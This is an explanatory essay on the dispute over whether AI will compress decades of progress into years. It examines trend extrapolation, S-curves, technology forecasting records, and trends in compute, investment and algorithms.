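# Will AI compress decades of progress into years? The dispute over extrapolating trends

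## The claim that AI will compress decades of progress, and who disputes it

In 2019 the best language models (programs that learn to write from vast amounts of text) were barely coherent. By 2026 they were writing most of the code at some of the companies that build them, and in November one helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859. Some researchers expect a far larger change. They argue that once AI can do scientific research in place of people, it will compress decades of progress into a few years. The best-known form of this claim is "a century in a decade". It goes further than the claim that AI will be transformative, which means that AI will change the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. That change could take fifty years.

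The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, both of the research group Forethought, set out the claim at length in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They ask readers to imagine everything that science and technology would produce by 2125 at the last century's pace arriving within ten years instead. To show the scale, they speed up the past tenfold. If the century from 1925 had taken a decade, astronauts would have walked on the Moon in mid-1929, and the first atomic test would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. The missile crisis is the more telling example because nobody involved would have thought any faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to an ordinary century of invention in which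 people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

They expect mathematics, computer science and computational biology to speed up more than particle physics and drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. They do not say that the decade has begun, but they think AI will probably match the combined research effort of all human scientists within twenty years, possibly within ten. They think a century of progress in the decade after that is more likely than not, provided that developers keep scaling AI up and do not agree to slow down. They base this estimate on a growth model that uses current AI trends. People often confuse the estimate of when AI will reach the level of human researchers with the estimate of how fast progress will be afterwards, but it is possible to accept either one without the other.

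### Four links

The argument runs through four links:

1. The inputs to AI (money, computing power, better algorithms) keep growing, and capabilities grow with them.
2. AI comes to do most AI research.
3. AI then improves faster than it did with human researchers alone.
4. Faster AI progress speeds up the rest of science, and the economy with it.

Link 1 needs measures of both inputs and capabilities. Forecasters measure inputs by effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. A developer who doubles the number of chips and finds an algorithm that needs half the computation has raised effective compute fourfold. To measure capabilities, the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, computes its own version, AECI. METR, a nonprofit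 that evaluates AI systems, measures time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that an AI system completes with a stated reliability, usually 50%. A system with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

For link 2, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has defined an end point called the "superhuman AI researcher", which is AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In June 2026, Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported in the company's *When AI builds itself* that Claude was still short of this. It already matched or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but it fell well short of them in choosing which goals to pursue.

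Link 3 does not follow automatically from link 2. An engineer who works four times faster does not make AI improve four times faster, because research also needs experiments, and experiments need chips. Labor uplift is how many times faster a worker gets work done with AI than without it. Acceleration of overall progress is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they did in an earlier period, and is usually much smaller than labor uplift. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median answer implied a labor uplift of about 4x, which the company thought somewhat too high. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated the acceleration of overall progress there at about 2x, with a plausible range of 1.3x to 3x.

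In *Updates from METR report*, a short response to METR's findings, the Forethought researcher Tom Davidson (2026) argues that AI may soon automate AI research, but that progress may still not keep accelerating, for instance because the chips for experiments run short. If it does keep accelerating, the result is a software intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software ever faster without needing more chips.

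Link 4 extends the argument from computers to the physical world. Favaro and Clark are confident about much of the rest of the argument but cautious here. They note that no amount of intelligence can reveal what a drug does over decades of use before those decades have passed. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that the overall pace of progress is an average, so medicine could stand still and the world could still get its century of development from mathematics, computer science and simulation. Even if it did, a hundred years of progress concentrated in a few theoretical fields would change daily life much less than the years from 1925 to 2025 did.

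Some of the four links are also more necessary than others. MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario has no software feedback loop, yet it still produces more than a century of progress in a decade, because chips and algorithms keep improving after AI has caught up with human researchers. Davidson likewise expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster, even if it never accelerates beyond that. A weak link 3 would therefore make the change slower and less sudden without ruling it out. The claim does fail without link 4, because AI could then become very capable while the world kept changing at its usual speed.

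The history of technology trends, the growth of computing power and the measured capabilities of AI systems bear on link 1. Models of research and measurements inside AI companies bear on links 2 and 3, and the history of earlier technologies bears on link 4. Surveys, markets, old predictions and insiders' testimony bear on the whole chain, because a single date for transformative AI depends on all four links.

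### Extending a trend, and two ways to be wrong

Much of the case rests on trend extrapolation, which means forecasting by assuming that a measured quantity will keep changing as it has so far. Favaro and Clark give an example. In March 2024, Anthropic's best model could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later the figure was an hour and a half, and a year after that it was 12 hours. If the trend holds, they write, before the end of 2026 AI could complete tasks that take people days, and in 2027 it could complete tasks that take weeks.

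Such a forecast can fail because of parameter uncertainty, which means not knowing the exact numbers in a model whose form is assumed to be right. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), all of the AI Futures Project, revised their estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his median from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5. Even a small change in doubling time compounds. Starting from 12 hours, three years of doubling every 5.5 months gives about 1,100 hours, or roughly half a working year, while doubling every 4 months gives about 6,100 hours, or three working years.

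Structural uncertainty is the harder problem: not knowing which model is right, including whether the causes of a past trend will persist. For example, a quantity might grow exponentially, at a constant rate *r*, or follow an S-curve that flattens out as it nears some ceiling *K*. In the standard S-curve, the growth rate at level *x* is *r*(1 − *x*/*K*), so when *x* is 1% of the ceiling, the two growth rates differ by only 1%. Early data therefore fit both curves about equally well, but the exponential forecast keeps rising past *K* while the S-curve forecast levels off there.

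People have argued over this for decades. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes the long dispute between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who sees exponential growth in the history of technology, and the forecaster Theodore Modis, who sees the middle of an S-curve. They hardly disagreed about the facts, since Modis's own research supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's best-known book. Using an S-curve did not guarantee Modis an accurate forecast, however. In 2005 he fitted one to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72%, but in the United States it has since reached about 92%.

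AI forecasters face the same problem with the time horizon. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) lists among the "huge weaknesses" of its method that people disagree about whether the horizon grows faster than exponentially as effective compute rises, and that the answer can change the forecast enormously. A forum post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, attributed the recent fast growth to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which was taking up a rapidly rising share of developers' computing power. Because that share cannot rise forever, the post predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027. More data points would narrow the estimate of the doubling time but do much less to settle whether the doubling will continue, and an error band around a single curve leaves out that uncertainty.

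### Who holds what

The AI Futures Project is the clearest example of a group that expects the whole chain soon. Before METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Kokotajlo, the member with the shortest forecasts, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Afterwards, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that one would probably arrive during 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. The group's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also defends link 4, disputing both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that AI progress has strict "speed limits". Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now also expects very rapid progress very soon, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans at nearly every mental task, by 2030.

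Anthropic's published view is close to this on the first three links. Favaro and Clark think the trend is unlikely to stall, gains will probably compound while people still set the direction, and full self-improvement is plausible. But they expect slower processes outside the laboratory to determine how quickly things change for most people. Davidson is less sure about the third link. METR's findings made him much more inclined to expect early automation of AI research, but only moderately more inclined to expect an intelligence explosion, which he says "still could go either way".

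A different group accepts where AI is heading but doubts how fast and how far it will go. The philosopher Dan Williams, who speaks for this group, calls its position "responsible AI scepticism". In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) observes that each of the believers' predictions combines a view about direction with a view about speed and scale. He accepts that AI is coming to do more of AI research, to surpass people at more tasks and to change society. But he suspects that self-improvement will be slower than the believers expect, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and social change more gradual. Among other responsible sceptics he names the psychologist Steven Pinker, the policy researcher Séb Krier and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who with Sayash Kapoor wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, the essay that the AI Futures Project was answering.

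One of Williams's reasons is that extraordinary events are rare, so a prediction of the fastest transformation in history should start with a low probability. This is a form of the outside view, which means forecasting from how similar cases turned out rather than from the details of the case itself. He also reports a case where such caution failed. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions) gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025.

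Williams's distinction is useful, but agreement about direction doesn't settle the dispute, because "a century in a decade" is a claim about speed. Someone who expects AI to take over AI research by 2060 and to add one percentage point to economic growth agrees with MacAskill and Moorhouse about direction but rejects their claim entirely. Such a person can no longer dismiss the subject, though. Williams grants that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive, and he thinks this should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

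Some critics reject the premise. The bluntest is the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport, who wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026) that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines or even whether they are possible, and that larger language models alone will not get there. He regards the idea that AI will find the missing steps by itself as a futurist trope from the 1960s. In Scientific American, Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, similarly complained of a "hype train" of talk about self-improvement. Favaro and Clark answer that AI seldom advances through great insights. Mostly, they say, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at that. The two sides disagree about whether the missing innovations are incremental. METR's 2x is evidence that AI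 can speed up incremental innovation, but it is weaker evidence about the rare conceptual breakthroughs on which Newport's case depends.

### How much each side is willing to assert

Mark Fisher and John Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, divide the same debate differently, into "transformationalists" and "skeptics". They split each camp into a strong and a weak form by its tolerance for epistemic risk, roughly the willingness to assert what the evidence cannot yet settle. Strong transformationalists such as Kurzweil hold that radical change is inevitable. Weak ones, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, consider it likely if present trends continue and superintelligence is technically feasible. Weak skeptics such as Modis are equally willing to forecast the long run but prefer a different curve. Strong skeptics think nobody can usefully forecast that far. The economist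 Daron Acemoglu, for example, deliberately limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years.

On this scheme, two people can share a method and still disagree about AI, as Kurzweil and Modis do, and two people in the same camp can disagree about whether forecasting makes sense. Fisher and Severini trace the split to three questions that they consider beyond scientific proof: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, over what time span prediction is reasonable, and whether technical progress will accelerate, hold steady or stagnate. They argue that the transformationalists carry the heavier burden because they need a favourable answer to all three, and that those who claim certainty carry the most. MacAskill and Moorhouse carry less because they hold the weak form of the position, claiming only "more likely than not". Newport also risks being wrong when he states flatly that today's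 leading companies cannot build superintelligence, since that is a confident forecast too.

In January 2025, Fisher and Severini described the dispute as fundamentally philosophical, a view that has held up only in part. Since then, METR has measured acceleration inside a leading company, and both Davidson and the AI Futures Project changed their forecasts within days of the result. The time spans under discussion have also shrunk. A strong skeptic could once decline to discuss the singularity by saying it was too far off to study, but a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would fall well within even Acemoglu's ten-year horizon.

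## How well technology trends have predicted the future

Forecasters were extending technology trends long before AI, so researchers can check how well the method has worked. The two main rules are Moore's law and Wright's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later the head of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year, and in 1975 he revised the pace to about every two years. In its general form, Moore's law holds that the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage every year. Wright's law, which goes back to Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft production, holds that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production (the total made so far) doubles. If production stopped, cost would keep falling under Moore's law but not under Wright's.

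### Forecasting the past

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these two laws and four rivals on 62 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer and industrial chemicals. For each technology, they had 10 to 39 years of annual data on production and inflation-adjusted cost per unit. They used hindcasting, which means fitting a law to the data up to some past year, forecasting the later years and comparing the forecast with what happened.

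Nagy and colleagues found that Wright's law forecast costs best, with Moore's law close behind. A typical forecast was off by about 10% after one year, by a factor of 1.5 after ten years and by a factor of nearly 3 after twenty. The choice of law made little difference, since errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. One of the six laws, which combined time and production, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. A good fit to the past is therefore weak evidence that a curve will forecast well, especially when the curve has extra parameters.

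Moore's and Wright's laws performed almost equally well because production had grown exponentially in almost every case, and when it does, both laws predict the same fall in cost. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, confirmed this on 51 products and technologies and showed that the two methods have the same expected error if production grows at a constant rate. They also warn that falling costs may cause production to grow, rather than the reverse, since a cheaper product sells more.

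So these records cannot show whether time or effort drives progress, and the difference matters when effort changes. Nagy and colleagues give the example of solar panels, whose production was doubling about every three years. If production suddenly grew faster, Wright's law would predict that costs would fall faster, while Moore's law would predict that they would keep falling at the same rate. The same problem arises with AI, because developers have been raising spending and computing power as capabilities have improved. A chart of capabilities against dates therefore cannot show what would happen if spending stopped growing.

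### How errors grow with distance

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, went further and derived how large the errors should be. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

*y*(next year) = *y*(this year) + *μ* + noise

Here *y* is the log of the cost, and the drift *μ* is its average yearly change, which is negative for an improving technology. In a random walk, shocks have lasting effects. If a materials shortage raises the cost one year, the next year's change starts from that higher cost, and the cost has no tendency to return to its earlier trend line.

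To make a forecast, they average the yearly changes over the last *m* years and continue at that rate from the latest price. After *t* years, the variance of the forecast error is proportional to

*t* + *t*²/*m*

The *t* term comes from new shocks, which accumulate each year. The *t*²/*m* term comes from estimating the drift from limited data, because even a small error in the estimated drift makes the forecast more wrong every year.

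With seven years of data, roughly the length of the record for modern language models, the formula gives 2 + 4/7, or about 2.6, for a forecast two years ahead and 7 + 49/7, or 14, for one seven years ahead. The variance is therefore 5.4 times as large at seven years, and the typical error, which is its square root, is about 2.3 times as large. Because the errors are in logarithms, a forecast that is typically off by a factor of 1.5 after two years is off by a factor of about 2.6 after seven. Even an unlimited record would shrink the typical seven-year error by only 29%, because more data about the past doesn't help predict future shocks.

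Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, making more than 6,000 forecasts up to twenty years ahead, each from only five yearly changes. The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as in its simplest version because good and bad years tended to come in runs. The model matched the data well once they allowed for these runs (which raises the 2.3 above to about 2.6). Forecasts up to eleven years ahead showed no significant bias, but at the longest distances progress was slightly slower than forecast.

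This is a good result for such a crude method, but two details weaken it as support for AI forecasts. Technologies that improved faster were also noisier, with yearly noise roughly three quarters the size of the yearly improvement, and AI is improving very fast. Farmer and Lafond also started with 66 technologies and kept only those that had improved significantly over their whole record, which forecasters could not have seen in advance. They dropped nuclear power, for example. Commercial nuclear power and practical solar panels both appeared in the late 1950s, but the cost of nuclear electricity has since risen two- or threefold, while solar modules had become about 2,330 times cheaper by 2013.

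The formula also assumes that the drift and the size of the shocks never change, although it does account for parameter uncertainty through the *t*²/*m* term. Farmer and Lafond point out that if the drift wanders over time, squared errors can grow even faster than *t*². They found no sign of this in their data, and the errors they measured include the effects of any breaks in trend those technologies went through. They conclude that breaks happen but were neither large nor common enough to make forecasting useless. This is reassuring about the average technology, but much less so about the risk of an unusual break in a particular one.

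### Trends that broke and trends that kept going

A forecast for a single technology can miss by far more than the typical error, as processor clock speeds show. In 1978 Intel's 8086 chip ran at 5 megahertz, or five million cycles per second. By late 2004 the company's fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3,800. Anyone who extended those 26 years of growth for another twenty would have expected more than 600,000 megahertz in 2024, when the fastest desktop chips ran at about 6,000. That forecast would have been a hundred times too high, compared with a typical twenty-year error of about three times in the study by Nagy and colleagues. Growth in clock speed broke down because engineers could no longer lower the voltage each time they shrank the transistors, so faster chips ran too hot. But the number of transistors on a chip kept growing, and manufacturers used them to put several processors side by side.

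The aircraft speed record stopped rising for a different reason, which was economic. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes how the record climbed through three or four generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its physical limits and a better one replaced it. The record has stood at about 3,500 km/h since 1976 because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

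Experts have also predicted breaks in trends that did not come. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) notes that most models of energy and the economy had overestimated the cost of renewables and underestimated how quickly people would install them. Alexander adds that official forecasters repeatedly expected yearly solar installations to level off, and that the United Nations has repeatedly expected falling birth rates to flatten out sooner than they did. All these trends must end eventually, but the forecasters misjudged when.

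Simple extrapolation overestimated the growth of solar power, while an expert scenario now looks too low. In 2015 Farmer and Lafond noted that, if trends continued, solar could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. An optimistic scenario from the International Energy Agency had solar panels generating 16% of the world's electricity in 2050. By 2024 panels were generating about 7% of electricity, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use. The world now looks likely to reach the agency's figure decades early, but the extrapolated figure is out of reach. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production seemed more likely than cost to stray from exponential growth, which matters for AI because spending on chips is a trend in production.

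Trends can also steepen. Nagy and colleagues point out that computing has improved faster than exponentially over long periods, so Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over short spans.

### Why the early part of an S-curve looks exponential

Besides the ceiling *K* and the growth rate *r*, the standard S-curve has a midpoint *T*, the date when it reaches half the ceiling and begins to slow. Early data contain very little information about that date. Well before the midpoint, the curve's height at time *t* is almost exactly *K* × *e*^(−*rT*) × *e*^(*rt*). The last factor is ordinary exponential growth. The ceiling and the midpoint affect the early curve only through the product of the first two factors, so a later midpoint can offset a higher ceiling. If the ceiling is ten times higher and the midpoint is later by the time the early curve takes to grow tenfold, the early data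 will look the same.

Three quantities that all start at 1 and at first double about once a year show how late the difference appears:

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 8 |
| 5 | 24 | 31 | 32 |
| 10 | 91 | 506 | 1,024 |

In year three the three forecasts differ by at most about 7%. If the pattern Farmer and Lafond found holds, a technology that improves this fast would have shocks of around a factor of 1.7 every year, which would hide a difference that small. By year ten the forecasts differ by a factor of eleven.

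In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) ran into this problem when they fitted an S-curve to the time horizons METR had measured for 15 leading AI models. They estimated that the midpoint had already passed, in June 2025, whereas an earlier S-curve fit by METR had put it far in the future. Since an S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the midpoint, the new fit implied that time horizons would never exceed twice their June 2025 level. The next model released was already far above the curve, and Alexander put the paper first in a list of premature S-curves.

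That is a little unfair to Ge and colleagues, who wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were and wrote that they were not offering a rigorous forecast themselves. They said that nobody could rule out either curve from the data alone, and the quick failure of their own curve supports that point. It is also hard to tell from the data whether a trend is speeding up. Many believe that time horizons began to grow faster around 2024, but the METR researcher Joel Becker notes in *Straight lines on graphs* that about 20 usable data points are too few to distinguish a real change of pace from luck.

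A more lasting contribution from Ge and colleagues is a model in which several S-curves multiply each other. They treat an AI system's ability as the product of its base model and its skill at reasoning step by step, each of which grows along its own S-curve. They prove that a product of staggered S-curves keeps growing roughly exponentially until the last one passes its midpoint, with the growth rate falling as each component flattens. The model also describes aircraft engines fairly well. It implies that an exponential trend can continue even though each method behind it eventually runs out, provided that people keep finding new ones in time. A critic who shows that one method is running out therefore still needs to argue that no successor is coming.

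In the Oxford doctoral thesis *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) identifies biases in the standard ways of fitting these curves and notes that energy forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies that matter most for cutting emissions.

### What doubt about the model does to a date

Doubt about a trend is not in itself a reason to expect a late date, though some people treat it as one. Suppose that on the present trend AI will reach some milestone in 2032. A forecaster who is sure that the trend will hold, and unsure only about its exact slope, might give a 5% chance to 2029 or earlier and a 5% chance to a date after 2036. Another forecaster has the same data but doubts the trend itself, and so mixes three models in which the trend continues (weight 50%), speeds up (25%) or levels off (25%). These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic works the same way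 with others.

| Chance of reaching the milestone by the end of | 2029 | 2032 | 2036 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues (weight 50%) | 5% | 50% | 95% | 100% |
| Trend speeds up (weight 25%) | 50% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Trend levels off (weight 25%) | 0% | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| Mixture | 15% | 50% | 75% | 88% |

Each figure in the bottom row is the weighted average of the three above it. For 2029, that is half of 5% plus a quarter of 50%, or 15%. Both the confident and the doubtful forecaster give even odds of reaching the milestone by 2032, but the doubtful one thinks much earlier and much later dates are more likely. The chance of reaching it by 2029 rises from 5% to 15%, and the chance of waiting beyond 2036 rises from 5% to 25%. A government that prepares only for 2032 would neglect both possibilities.

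This mixture gives a late date only if the weights change. With 40% on levelling off and 10% on speeding up, the even-odds date moves to about 2034. Moving it beyond 2036 requires putting more than half of the total weight on levelling off. That may be right, but it is a claim about AI that needs its own evidence, which uncertainty doesn't provide. Early dates need their own evidence too, since even with 40% on speeding up and 10% on levelling off, the even-odds date moves only to about 2031.

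Faster progress can bring the milestone forward by at most the six years that remain until 2032, whereas levelling off can delay it by decades or prevent it altogether. The average wait is therefore much longer in the mixture than on the trend alone, even though the even-odds date is the same. Sceptics are right to stress the chance of a long delay, but levelling off causes one only if the ceiling is near or below the milestone. In the earlier table, the quantity with a ceiling of 1,000 reaches 500 only one year later than the quantity with no ceiling.

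Alexander suggests that people who know nothing about what drives a trend should base the weights on Lindy's law, which predicts that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. In the law's simplest form, a trend that has run for *T* years has a probability of *T*/(*T* + *s*) of lasting another *s* years. Dating the current era of AI from 2019 gives *T* = 7, so the trend has a 2/9 (22%) chance of ending within two years. It has a 7/13 (54%) chance of lasting another six years, to 2032, which is close to the weight in the example.

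The rule assumes that we encountered the trend at a random moment in its life. People usually notice a trend once it has become spectacular, which may well be late in its life. The rule also can't be used to predict whether progress will speed up or slow down when the trend ends. It is useful mainly against someone who claims to know nothing about the causes of AI progress yet is confident that progress will stop next year.

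### Is a chart evidence without a cause?

A more radical objection is that a trend without an explanation is no evidence at all. In a 2009 lecture, the physicist David Deutsch said that predicting a statistical trend will continue, without a good account of its cause, amounts to saying "a wizard did it". Many charts support his point. Over the last 150 years, the inflation-adjusted price of coal has moved by a factor of about three with no long-term direction, so extending each decade's rise or fall would not have helped an investor predict the next. Company revenues can grow severalfold a year for a while, but no company can outgrow the world economy.

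Defenders of extrapolation reply that it has a measured record in some fields, and that the record is evidence even if nobody can explain it. Farmer and Lafond's model used only past costs, with no information about why any technology had become cheaper, and it still predicted the size of its own errors reasonably well. An insurer can likewise price car insurance without knowing why any particular driver will crash. People with detailed causal explanations have often done worse. For several decades, expert forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. Becker says that most people who now trust straight-line extrapolations in AI were suspicious of them at first, and changed their minds only after seeing that the extrapolations were more accurate than their own guesses.

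Deutsch's objection fails in its absolute form, but it limits how far the reply can go. The forecasting record that Farmer and Lafond measured covers unit costs, such as the cost of a watt of solar capacity or a kilogram of plastic, in technologies that had kept improving. Nobody has run a comparable test on dozens of measures of machine ability, because dozens of long records do not exist. A causal account is also most valuable when the inputs behind a trend are about to change, which is when Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts. In 2004, an engineer who understood heat in chips had better grounds for a forecast than someone who only extended the trend line. Alexander agrees that understanding the process is the best way to forecast and offers Lindy's law only as a fallback. A forecaster can therefore extrapolate a trend for a few years while its inputs keep growing as before,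 but forecasting further ahead requires explaining what will keep them growing or what will replace them.

A trend line can be correct and still not answer the question people care about. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this point in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, published on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that it is easy to find a measure of AI that forms a straight line, such as perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text. But nobody could have worked out in advance which level of perplexity corresponds to which level of skill at chess, and nobody knows which level would make an AI system dangerous. For this reason, Yudkowsky and Soares don't use such charts to predict when superhuman AI will arrive, though they expect it to be catastrophic. Solar panel price trends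 don't have this problem because the price is what buyers want to know.

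## Trends in computing power, investment and algorithms

AI has improved largely because each year developers use more and better chips, spend more money and improve their training methods. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated on 5 November, gives the main growth rates.

| Input | Growth per year | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5× | Arithmetic operations used to train leading language models, since 2020 |
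| Training cost | 3.5× | Money spent on those training runs |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | Computing power that the average dollar spent on AI chips buys, after inflation, since 2023 |
| New computing capacity | 2.5× | Total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 |

To estimate training compute, researchers multiply the number of a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the number of words or word fragments in its training data, then by six, because each parameter takes about six operations per fragment. Companies often publish neither figure. MacAskill and Moorhouse note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that most estimates for the largest recent runs are informal. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6× for the trend since 2020, but the interval for 2022 to 2024 was 1.5× to 11.8×.

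The trend is least certain in recent years. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At 5× a year, a developer should have passed 2 × 10²⁷ during 2026, and one may have done so without disclosing it. But there are also signs of a real slowdown. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a finding that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours also thinks that growth in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, has slowed somewhat. Its *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026, attributes this to developers finding reinforcement learning more worthwhile.

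Higher spending (3.5× a year) and better chips (1.49× a year) together account for the growth in training compute, since multiplying them gives about 5.2×, close to the measured 5×. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth. If budgets stopped growing, better chips alone would raise training compute by only about 49% a year. That rate is an average: performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

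A growing share of the money comes from customers. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd calculated that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2× in 2024 and 4.7× in 2025. In the first months of 2026 it was growing at an annual rate of 8×, but by the end of September 80,000 Hours put the rate for the year at 5.5×. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's computing spending is growing about 4× a year and OpenAI's about 3×.

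### Multiplying the trends

80,000 Hours estimates that effective compute is growing 12× a year, by multiplying 4× for training compute by 3× for better algorithms. With Epoch AI's current figure of 5× for training compute, the product is 15×. MacAskill and Moorhouse include another 3× for improvements made after pretraining, such as tool use and better prompting, which takes their total above 30×. This additional 3× is the weakest of the factors, because it comes from an informal estimate that Anthropic gave without explaining its reasoning.

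Effective compute grew about 300,000-fold between GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic for a few paragraphs, and GPT-4. If the trends hold, 80,000 Hours expects developers to be able to train a model with 300,000 times as much effective compute as GPT-4 by around 2028. Raw computing power would grow about 1,000-fold, and better algorithms would multiply its effect by about 300.

### Biological anchors

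The best-known attempt to use such growth rates to predict when transformative AI would arrive is a long draft report that Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated in 2020. If a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a person takes about a billion seconds (32 years) to become a capable adult, then a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. Cotra called such estimates biological anchors. The largest, about 10⁴¹ operations, covered all the computation in animal nervous systems over the course of evolution. She gave most of the weight to anchors between these two, which were estimates of the computation needed to train a neural network about as powerful as a brain.

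Cotra then forecast three trends: how much computation a dollar would buy, how far improved algorithms would reduce the computation needed, and how much somebody would pay for a single training run. From these, she calculated the largest affordable run for each future year. Her probability of transformative AI by that year was the weighted share of her estimates of required computation that such a run would meet. Her median was around 2050.

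Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that the anchors provide no information about when human-level AI will arrive. He argued that the computation an AI system needs depends on its algorithms, and that engineered systems use resources so differently from brains that the amount one uses doesn't constrain the amount the other needs. He gave the example of power consumption. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but that was no reason to expect human-level AI in the year engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts.

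Events have partly supported this. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, some twenty human lifetimes of learning by Cotra's estimate, without transforming the economy. Cotra had expected something like this because she thought early AI would learn less efficiently than people, and she gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%. But a range from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ rules out very little, which supports much of Yudkowsky's point. With a range this wide, the date also depends heavily on how fast effective compute grows. It would cross the whole range in about 15 years if it grew 15× a year, and in about 36 years if it grew 3× a year.

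Cotra's report was most wrong about the speed of algorithmic progress. Scott Alexander later reviewed its inputs and found most of the others roughly right. Cotra had only one study to go on, which found that the computation needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. She adjusted the figure downward, partly because researchers tune their methods to the benchmarks they report, and assumed that the computation needed would halve every two to three years. Later work on language models put the halving time at about eight months. Over ten years, that gives a 33,000-fold gain, compared with 16-fold for halving every two and a half years. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026) cites Alexander's conclusion that this error may have made Cotra's forecast more than a decade too late.

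Alexander's finding doesn't show that the anchors themselves were sound, because a forecaster could have been right about the growth rates without knowing how much computation was enough. The eight-month figure also has problems.

### How fast algorithms improve

The figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, about 231 of which came with enough detail to use. All had been through the same few tests of text prediction, so old and new models were comparable. The analysis starts from a standard scaling law:

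*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

Here *L* is the model's prediction error, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the amount of training data. *E* is the error that no model could remove, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. Ho and colleagues assumed that better algorithms have the same effect as adding parameters and data, and that each effect grows by a constant percentage a year. They then found the percentages that best fitted the results. By this estimate, the computation needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months (95% interval 5 to 14 months), a gain of nearly 3× a year.

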